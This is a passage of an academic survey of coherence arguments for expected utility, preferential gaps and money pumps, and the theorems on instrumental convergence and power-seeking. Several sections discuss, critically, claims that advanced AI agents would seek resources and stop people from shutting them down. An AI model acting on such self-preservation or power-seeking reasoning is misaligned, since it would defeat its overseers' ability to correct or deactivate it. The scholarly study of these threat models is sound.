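A set of histories is still not enough when several agents run the same program. Suppose two office robots each have the goal "I am first at the coffee machine". One succeeds in the histories where ROBOT-1 arrives first and the other in those where ROBOT-2 does. They share a deictic goal, yet no history satisfies both of them. The shared goal is a rule that gives a set of histories for each agent and time. Philosophers formalize this with *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with one individual and one moment marked. David Lewis used them in 1979 to describe beliefs about oneself. They let a theorist state a deictic goal precisely, but the goal is then no longer a set of world states.

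Stating a goal does not enable an agent to act on it. In an example by the philosopher John Perry, a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, and stops only when he realises that he is that person. Similarly, a robot instructed that ROBOT-2 should move aside cannot act on the instruction until it can tell that it is ROBOT-2. Adding a constant "I" to the planner's logic would let the program express this fact, but Agre replied that expressing it is the easy part, because the agent still has to keep track of the things its goals are about. In Pengi, a bee remains the-bee-I-am-attacking only while a marker follows it across the screen.

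## Utility functions and the coherence arguments

A STRIPS program has a goal because a programmer gave it one. Many writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it had a utility function even if nobody gave it one, because otherwise it would needlessly lose things it wants. Their argument combines a theorem about consistent preferences with stories about people who make trades that leave them worse off, and most of the dispute is about how the stories relate to the theorem.

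### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences among *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. In its modern form, the theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
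- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high for X as for Y.

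The proof builds this function. For the cup robot, hot coffee is the best outcome and a broken cup the worst. The axioms guarantee a probability *p* at which the robot is indifferent between cold coffee for certain and a gamble that gives hot coffee with probability *p* and a broken cup otherwise. For this robot *p* is 0.6, which becomes the utility of cold coffee. In a lottery with an even chance of cold coffee and a broken cup, independence allows the gamble to replace the cold coffee, so the lottery is equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of hot coffee and a broken cup otherwise. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the robot prefers the lottery with the larger chance. If the robot could not compare some gambles with cold coffee, there might be no single *p*, and the construction would fail at its first step.

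If an agent violates an axiom, no utility function represents its preferences, but the theorem does not address whether the agent will incur losses or come to any other harm.

### From bad trades to expected utility

In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. His best-known example is a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis from one city to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives a long popular version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom,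 and ends up with the original slice but a penny poorer. This is a *dominated strategy*, because another available strategy (keeping the slice) does strictly better. A series of offers that extracts money in this way is a *money pump*.

Yudkowsky's hospital example shows how consistent choices can be described with a number. An administrator called Robert has $100 million and cares only about how many lives it saves. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down dialysis machines, he could save more people by reallocating the same money. If no reallocation would save more lives, an observer can describe his choices as putting one consistent price on a life, say $500,000, even if Robert has no such figure in mind. Complications arise when single items are very expensive.

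The first premise of the general argument is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue such strategies. If both premises hold, these systems will be representable as expected-utility maximizers, but the argument does not establish what they would seek.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

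In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems cited for the first premise and found that none of them establishes it. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Money pump arguments constrain preferences, but they are not theorems, and their premises are debatable.

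Thornley's main target was completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and completeness allows only one of them. Completeness can look trivially true because an agent that has to choose will choose something in either case. Suppose a collector owns a first edition (A), could swap it for a box of her grandmother's letters (B), and prefers neither to the other. If she is *indifferent*, she likes each at least as much as the other, and any small change should create a preference. She would prefer the letters to A−, which is keeping the book but losing a dollar. If she has a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out, she likes neither at least as much as the other, and losing a dollar may well not create a preference between the book and the letters. In that case, she prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them.

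No utility function fits these attitudes. She has no preference between A and B, so the function would have to give them equal utilities. The same is true of B and A−. A and A− would then have equal utilities too, although she prefers A.

Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, discusses a money pump aimed at such gaps. The collector knows all the offers in advance:

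- Node 1: she holds A, and a dealer offers B for it. If she declines, trading ends and she keeps A.
- Node 2: she holds B, and the dealer offers A− for it. If she declines, she keeps B.

She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so she may accept at both node 1 and node 2. If she does, she ends up with the book she started with and one dollar less.

Thornley answers with the rule that an agent who has turned down an option should not later choose anything they like less than that option. At node 2 the collector has already turned down A, so the rule forbids A− and she keeps the letters. She ends with A or B, and neither is worse for her than anything else on offer. The rule does not make her act against any preference, because she never preferred A− to the letters.

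Even in a longer series of offers, the rule won't force her to choose against her preferences if she looks ahead. Suppose she has turned down A and now faces B and C. She likes B less than A, so the rule tells her to take C. This goes against her preferences only if she likes C even less than B. But then both options are worse than A, and she would have kept A if she had looked ahead. This reasoning assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she can predict her own later choices.

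The rule depends on her history. Someone with the same tastes who had inherited the letters and never owned the book would face the same two options at node 2, but could take A− without breaking the rule. A policy based only on the options now available must treat both people the same way. To follow the rule, the agent needs either a memory or a record of its history in its surroundings, much as the robot in the corridor example did better when it could remember its last move.

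The economist Michael Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, describes a simpler protection, which is to stick to the status quo when one cannot form a preference. The collector would decline the trade at node 1 without having to remember past choices or foresee later offers, because she only needs to know that she currently owns the book. A situated account would favour this rule, since people can usually check what they already have. However, the rule can make her miss opportunities. If the dealer at node 2 were offering the book *plus* a dollar, she would gain by accepting both trades, but the rule makes her refuse the first.

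### Replies in defence of completeness

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley with the *complete class theorem* from statistics. Suppose the cup robot does not know whether the kitchen door is locked. Driving straight there earns 10 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked. Fetching a key first earns 6 either way, and waiting for help earns 4 either way. Waiting is dominated by fetching the key, so no probability of an open door makes it the best policy. Driving straight there is best if the door is more than 60% likely to be open, and fetching the key is best if it is less likely. In general, given some technical conditions, the undominated policies are the ones that maximize expected utility for some assignment of probabilities.

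The complete class theorem assumes one number for each outcome, which an agent with gaps in its preferences does not have. Yudkowsky proposed using money pumps to justify the missing axioms. Whenever an agent cannot compare two goods, a trader swaps them in whichever direction helps complete a losing cycle, and the agent has no preference that would make it refuse. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule will refuse the swap that would complete the loss. That answer succeeds. The theorem is true of agents with complete preferences, but it gives no reason to expect agents to have them.

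Gustafsson's defence is more careful. It rests on a principle called Decision-Tree Separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. At node 2 the book is gone, and the fact that the collector once turned it down is a sunk cost. Taking A− is therefore not a mistake at that point. The mistake comes at node 1, where swapping could lead to something worse than A and to nothing better. A cautious agent declines there, but Gustafsson shows that the same caution leads to a loss in a longer series. Here A−− is the book with two dollars less, and B− is the letters with one dollar less:

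| Node | Stop with | Or else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | go on to node 2 |
| 2 | A−− | go on to node 3 |
| 3 | B | go on to node 4 |
| 4 | B− | stop with A |

At node 4, a cautious agent might choose either option. Continuing past node 3 therefore risks B− and offers nothing better than B, so the agent would stop there with B. At node 2, it might then choose either A−− or B. Continuing past node 1 therefore risks A−− and offers nothing better than A−, so the agent stops at node 1 with A−, although it could have kept A for free.

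Thornley's rule, read literally, does not quite cover this case, because an agent sure it would end up choosing B could still take A− at node 1, having turned nothing down yet. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a stronger rule. The agent compares whole plans at the start, discards any plan that is worse than another, and breaks later ties by avoiding those it discarded. Stopping with A− is worse than the plan that leads to A, so the agent goes on, and for similar reasons it never takes A−− or B−. Petersen proves that agents following this rule also avoid dominated plans under uncertainty.

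Petersen's rule violates Separability, so the two sides disagree about whether to accept that principle. For anyone who accepts it, Gustafsson's argument still supports a claim about what rationality requires. It is much weaker as a prediction about machines, because an engineer could build one that takes account of the options it has turned down. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and take Thornley's and Petersen's results as a reason to doubt Separability itself. They also note that Gustafsson uses completeness to argue for the other axioms, so those arguments are in doubt too if completeness fails.

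Money pumps work better against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson imagines someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. Call the cups with one, two and three lumps A, B and C. The drinker is first offered A for a penny. If they decline, they can have B for free, and if they decline that too, they can choose between A and C for free. At the last step they would choose C, so at the middle step they would take B, which they prefer to C. At the start they are therefore choosing between A for a penny and B for free, and they pay because A is worth a penny more to them than B. To get A for free, they would have to choose it over C at the last step, against a definite preference. The collector never has to choose against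 a definite preference, which is why the argument against cycles is much stronger than the argument against gaps.

### Subagents and contracts

*Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) argues that gaps are unstable even if no dealer is trying to exploit them. It treats an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In its example, John and David share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. The pair therefore prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can get stuck with mushroom even when those two swaps would have got them pepperoni.

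Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is a partly random contract that John and David sign before trading starts. Suppose the pair begin with mushroom or anchovy, equally likely, and receive two offers, each equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they end with anchovy half the time, pepperoni three-eighths of the time and mushroom one-eighth. Under the contract, John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides in advance whether David gives up his. They then end with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. The contract has replaced the one-eighth chance of mushroom with an extra one-eighth chance of pepperoni, which both prefer. However the coin lands, a single utility function can describe the pair's choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

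The committee's inventors admit that it is oddly inconsistent, because its members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. The inventors suggest that the model fits cases where a designer or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent in advance. Thornley replied that an agent that looks ahead needs no contract, because it can accept anchovy in the hope of trading up to pepperoni and refuse to go back to mushroom. Wentworth objected that real agents do not know which trades they will meet, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Petersen's proofs cover uncertainty about offers, but not offers the agent has never conceived of. A separate result of Petersen's covers those offers in trees without chance events, and it limits how far an agent's preferences can become complete in practice.

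In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth also argued that once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences. Petersen replied that one choice does not reveal a preference, since an agent that picks B from a set containing A and B might pick A if offered the same set again. In the article, Petersen compares such an agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can tell where it will end up, but it was equally ready to walk the other way.

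Both points are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Thornley hopes to build AI systems with preference gaps between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to influence when they are shut down. For that purpose, Petersen needs the gap to affect how the system weighs its plans, while Wentworth wants it to show in the system's behavior. Wentworth has since accepted the central part of Thornley's criticism, writing that the classic theorems assume properties that do not obviously follow from being a powerful agent.

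### How any behaviour can maximize utility

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the opposite problem. If outcomes can be entire histories of the universe, then every agent maximizes expected utility. For example, an office robot that only drives in circles maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to each history in which the robot always does what its program prescribes, and 0 to every other history. The robot scores 1 whatever happens around it, and no policy could score higher. The same construction works for a robot that never moves. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes coherence as consistent with any history of behaviour. If outcomes are defined this way, the conclusion of the coherence argument is true of every possible machine, so it cannot be a reason to fear some machines in particular.

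The trick even lets us describe the collector as an expected-utility maximizer, by assigning utility 1 to histories in which she follows Thornley's rule and 0 to the rest. This does not refute Thornley's claim, which is about her preferences among A, A− and B. But whether an agent "maximizes utility" depends on what we count as an outcome.

In the discussion of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth called it "wildly misleading" to claim that all behaviour can be rationalized in this way, because the trick relies on a trivial notion of resources and outcomes. Shah answered that the claim was only that coherence arguments need further assumptions, and the two found that they basically agreed. A reader in the same discussion illustrated the need for such assumptions with Yudkowsky's example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange, makes three trades and ends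 with five apples and one orange. This is a pure loss if Alice wants fruit, but if an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, her total rises with each trade, from −23 to −21, −18 and −17.

The claim becomes testable again when outcomes are restricted to something definite. Robert's choices can fail the hospital test because lives and dollars can be counted. A prediction that an advanced AI system will not waste energy, money or computing power can fail in the same way. But the person applying the theorem supplies the restriction, and needs evidence that the system cares about that resource or that something will penalize it for waste. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goals. This is plausible for agents that already want something their own choices can thwart, and the coherence arguments apply only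 to such agents.

### What the arguments take for granted

The coherence arguments presuppose a restriction on which outcomes count as different. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and notes that without some limit on such descriptions, any inconsistency would disappear. A drinker with cyclic preferences could always insist that "coffee A when I could have had it for free" is a different outcome from coffee A. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. Under this rule, someone can distinguish two otherwise identical prospects if one involves having been a coward, but not merely because a different alternative was available. The rule may be sensible, but it rests on a judgement about which distinctions are reasonable, so the list of outcomes the theorem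 starts from already depends on part of a theory of rationality.

The arguments also assume that the agent knows its decision tree. Gustafsson insists on this because losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be irrational. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and will constantly meet people and events it has not foreseen, so one can't infer from most of its losses that its preferences are irrational. This limited foresight also weakens the other side's rules, which rely on looking ahead too. An agent whose strict preferences contain no cycles can still avoid ending up worse off than it began by sticking to the status quo, but it may miss gains.

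Finally, the preferences must exist before the choice and stay fixed during it. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to reach a certain ranking if one makes the comparison, so people need not carry a ranking of all possible options in their heads, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This answers the objection that a finite mind has no room for the ranking, but not the objection that a person, unlike a calculator, might reach a different result depending on the setting, the order of the questions or the role they are in at the time.

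### Utility without complete worlds

In 2020 Abram Demski challenged the first of these presuppositions from within the orthodox theory. In the usual picture, the basic objects of an agent's beliefs are possible worlds specified in full physical detail, and a utility function assigns each world a number that the agent could in principle compute. Demski thought this required too much of an agent. People care about tables, friends and cups of coffee without first having to work out what these are in terms of particles.

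A utility function can also be uncomputable even when the preference it represents is easy to understand. Suppose an agent in an endless world wants somebody to press a certain button at some time, so that worlds in which this happens have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. A program that reads through a world's history can output 1 as soon as it reaches a press, but it can never safely output 0, because the press might come later.

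Demski's alternative uses a theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, in which agents assign both probabilities and utilities to *propositions*. If A and B cannot both be true, the utilities must satisfy

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, "the coffee on the desk is hot" might have probability 0.3 and utility 10, and "the coffee on the desk is cold" might have probability 0.1 and utility 6. Then "there is coffee on the desk" has utility (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.4 = 9. The agent can then divide "hot" into "hot and black" and "hot with milk", and keep subdividing without ever reaching a complete world. Similarly, an agent that is 90% confident that somebody will press the button can value its situation at 0.9 and revise that value as it learns more, without evaluating any endless history.

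With this change, Demski repairs the theory and keeps expected utility. The repair suits an embedded agent, which is too small to represent complete worlds. But Bolker's representation theorem still assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't answer Thornley's argument. The repair also doesn't solve the problem that Demski and Garrabrant found with agents that know their own programs. The formula divides by probabilities, so if an agent is certain that it will not take some action, that action's utility is again undefined.

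### Preferences built from values, roles and norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that preferences are fundamental. They call preference a thin concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. People also use thick concepts, such as helpfulness, honesty or beauty, which both describe and evaluate, and they construct preferences from these as needed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model this in three stages. A person *evaluates* the options by several separate standards, *commensurates* the results by weighing them against each other where possible, and then *decides*. The second stage sometimes fails. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find no common measure, which leaves a gap in their preferences.

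A defender of utility functions can treat each standard as a feature and add up the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this assumes people can always trade the standards off against one another. They add that the total does not preserve the reasons for the trade-offs. The objection is fair, but their model, though more realistic, predicts less than a utility function does until somebody specifies how a person weighs standards such as honesty and kindness against each other.

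Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could have complete preferences within each context without having them across contexts. People are similar, in that they have different aims as parents and as workers, and within one role they usually accept trade-offs that they would refuse in general. If the system simply had a separate reward for each context and added the rewards up, it would gain by moving to contexts with higher rewards. An assistant might, for instance, talk its user into making easier requests. Building on Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that the system should have gaps in its preferences *between* different schedules of contexts, so that it works well on each task and has no reliable tendency to change the task. They concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale. The people affected would negotiate norms for the system's social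 role, such as that of a good assistant, and these norms would set the standards within each context. The agent's surroundings would then supply much of what the older theory places in a private ranking, as one would expect on a situated account.

### What a limited agent can still satisfy

In *On money pumps*, Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden proved that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still avoid exploitation by money pumps without missing any opportunities. They needed two further conditions to derive a single ordering of the options.

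Computation also limits how coherent an agent can be. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a much more intelligent machine will look coherent to humans because they may be unable to see where it falls short. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara showing that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can both obey the axioms and maximize the function exactly in a practical amount of time. It has to either settle for approximate maximization, or obey the axioms and give up even a good approximation. An embedded agent's computing takes time and energy from everything else it does, so the agent may do better by its own standards if it tolerates some inconsistency.

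Such an agent can still meet narrower conditions. Within one task, while its values stay the same, it has good reason to avoid cyclic preferences among the options it compares. If it cares about a measurable result and pays for it from one divisible budget, as Robert does, it gets less of that result than it could whenever it spends at inconsistent rates. If its preferences have gaps, it can avoid sure losses by remembering what it turned down, or by keeping what it has until something better comes along. None of these conditions gives it a single utility function over everything it might face. An argument that needs one must establish on other grounds, such as evidence about how people trained the system, that the agent's preferences are complete.

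## Instrumental convergence and the theorems about seeking power

We can't predict anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it maximizes a utility function unless we also know something about the function. Proponents of *instrumental convergence* think we can predict part of its behaviour anyway, because agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

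In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems will show certain "drives" unless their designers deliberately counteract them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to file a tax return, even though most have good reasons to do it.

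Bostrom instead wrote about instrumental *values*, which are convergent if attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values, and listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Bostrom also held the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If both claims are right, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself.

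Bostrom added qualifications that later summaries often drop. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. An agent's need for intelligence can also fall, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a suitable rock. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken the accessible resources may find none left.

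### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates the claim in Bostrom's thesis that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to make a billion, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the milk.

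Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an argument for catastrophe must show not only the second claim but also that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad gives a personal example: money would be useful, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors. The arguments must first explain what it is to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds that the existing accounts do not support the conclusions about danger.

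### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied what optimal policies in Markov decision processes have in common when the environment is fixed and the reward function varies.

Suppose the cup robot comes to a fork. It can roll onto a pad that switches it off for good, or enter a hall through a door that locks behind it. From the hall it can enter the kitchen, the library or the workshop, and it will stay in whichever room it enters. There are four end states, one reached by the pad and three through the hall.

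Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state *s* as an average over reward functions:

Power(*s*) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from *s* onwards, and E is the average. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

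A robot on the pad collects the same reward R forever, a total of R / (1 − γ), so the formula reduces to the average value of R. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the pad's power is 1/2. In the hall, the robot can pick the best of three rooms, so the hall's power is the average of the highest of three such rewards, which is 3/4. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many different goals. It doesn't require control over other people, although that might be one way to get it.

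These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If we averaged only over reward functions that favour the pad, the pad would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its *permutations*, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. A reward function and all its permutations form an *orbit*. For example, the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The pad has the highest reward in six of them, and one of the rooms has it in the other 18.

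The proof uses a symmetry, so it does not need to list the cases. If an assignment of rewards makes the pad best, swapping the pad's reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best, so the robot should enter the hall. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the hall as favour the pad. The same reasoning works whenever the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, under some further conditions on how the two sets of options are connected.

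"Most reward functions" therefore means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller set. Each permutation counts once, however likely anyone is to choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that when agents maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, optimal policies tend to avoid any state the agent can never leave, provided the agent could settle in other states instead. Shutdown is usually a state the agent can never leave. The paper concludes that these agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible.

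An optimal agent does not always seek power, even by this definition. In one of their examples, one action gives access to three lasting outcomes and another to two of those three. With rewards drawn uniformly at random, the first action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the second to a state with power 2/3. Yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best outcome is one of its two that often, and keeping the third available would require a detour.

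Turner and colleagues also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They say they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Retargetable agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, which might be a utility function, the reward function used in training or a number. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of the setting turns every case in which the first set is more likely into a case in which the second is more likely. If *n* suitably distinct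 permutations do this, at least *n* times as many settings in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first. At the fork, one can swap the pad's reward with that of any of the three rooms, so *n* is 3.

The condition is very broad. A robot that picks an end state at random satisfies it, because it ends up in a room three-quarters of the time whatever the setting, but a robot that always rolls onto the pad does not.

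Competence matters because a learning system can only respond to rewards it can find. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from a series of dangerous rooms. The DeepMind system that learned 49 Atari games from screen images could not learn to leave the game's first room, so changing the value of the items would not send it to another room. A system that can explore a few more rooms will fetch a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable and therefore to produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

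Turner and Tadepalli also question whether a reward function describes a trained agent's goals. In a separate 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner had argued that rewards change a network during training but don't necessarily become what the trained network pursues. Turner and Tadepalli still think that different rewards would produce different internal goals, but they call this speculation. Without that link, their theorem counts training settings, and we can infer little from it about the goals of the resulting agents.

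### One end state or three

If the rewards on the four end states are independent and identically distributed, with no ties, each state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Entering the hall is therefore best with probability 3/4.

Now suppose the robot can roll onto the pad forwards, backwards or sideways, and we describe "off" as three histories with separate rewards. Each side then has three outcomes, so the probability that the hall is best falls to 1/2, even though the building and the robot are the same as before.

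| Description of the outcomes | Probability that the hall is best |
|---|---|
| One off state, three rooms | 3/4 |
| Three off histories that the robot can choose among, three rooms | 1/2 |
| Three ways of reaching every end state, all open to choice | 3/4 |
| Three off histories that chance picks among, three rooms | 5/6 |

The last row assumes uniform rewards. If chance decides how the robot rolls onto the pad, the pad is worth the average of three rewards, which rarely exceeds the reward of the best room. A finer description therefore makes the pad more likely to be the better choice only if it divides the pad's side more finely than the other side and the robot can control which history occurs.

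Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which the prediction reverses depending on what the rewards attach to. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If rewards attach to the five possible first actions, most settings of the rewards lead it to choose one of the other four, and it dies. Most settings lead it down the ladder if the rewards attach instead to the rooms it can reach later. Their mathematics allows an outcome to be a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of an item, so whoever applies the theorem has to choose what counts as an outcome.

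Thorstad uses the same freedom to build an objection. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would enter, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

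A defender should accept the second alternative. A robot that cares about cups has no reason to prefer one way of counting sheep to another, but it has a reason to prefer the kitchen to the pad. This explains why the robot avoids the pad, but the explanation depends on what the robot cares about rather than on a count of reward functions.

Defining outcomes as whole histories can remove the tendency to acquire resources while leaving the tendency to survive. Suppose that at the first step the robot can fetch a master key to every door in the building, ignore the key or switch itself off. If it stays on, nine more steps follow, with two possible commands at each. If rewards attach to complete records of its commands, the robot fetches the key in 2^9 = 512 records and ignores it in another 512, so random rewards give it no tendency to fetch the key. It switches off at the start in only one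 record, so the tendency to stay on remains. Utilities over whole histories can represent any behaviour, so they were never likely to yield many predictions.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we sample at random, and calls a decision "grand-world" if its possible outcomes specify at least which act she chose. Gallow argues that real decisions are grand-world. If Sia loves calculating digits of pi, she may dislike interrupting the work to turn humanity into computers, and we should define the outcomes in a way that lets her care about the interruption.

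For a single decision between two acts, Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either one. In the fork example, if chance rather than the robot picks the room and rewards are uniform, the average reward of the three rooms is as likely to fall below the pad's reward as above it, so the hall loses its advantage. Among three or more acts, the odds can differ. If the values of the possible worlds are drawn from the same normal distribution, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to come out best, because an act with many possible results has an expected utility close to the average, while an act with a single sure result is more often very good or very bad. In one illustration with three acts, their probabilities of coming out best are 38%, 33% and 29%.

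Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and a bias towards acts that offer more choices later. The second matches Turner and colleagues' result about the fork, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival or power as such. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia cannot foresee what she will choose once she is smarter. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

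The criticism succeeds against the claim that rationality alone makes agents acquire resources. But Gallow's random desires are also odd, because they assume that how much Sia values one possible world is independent of how much she values any other, even if the two differ only in how a robot rolled onto a pad. Most goals that anyone would train an agent to pursue concern particular features of the world, such as whether cups are on desks, and assign the same value to thousands of histories. Money and energy are useful because so many of these goals require moving things around.

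### What training selects

Turner and Tadepalli's best reply to the problem of individuation starts from what makes a training method useful. People care about results in the world, so they want a method that can produce one robot to clean a room and another to deliver parcels. Turner and Tadepalli concede that an agent retargetable only over actions, such as its first motor command, seems less worrying, but they add that it would also be less useful. If they are right, what we want from training gives us a reason to treat "off" as one outcome and the rooms as three.

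The same reply undermines the assumption that rewards could go to any state. If training selects goals about the world, it selects *particular* ones, and permutations of those goals may be very unlikely. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a permutation, but Thorstad could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favor crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any likelier to have become a criminal.

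That comparison assumes that training resembles a decent upbringing. Turner and colleagues suspected that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, even when they try. Counting cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on which goals training actually produces.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much one can predict about agents without knowing anything about their training. Earlier models were quite specific. According to Tarsney, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, assumes a world of separate regions with fixed rules for how resources in one period produce resources in the next. Tarsney instead uses general decision trees and draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules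 none out and excludes total indifference. If one branch offers every gamble available on another and more, the agent is more likely to choose the branch with more gambles. If that branch extends the available gambles in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

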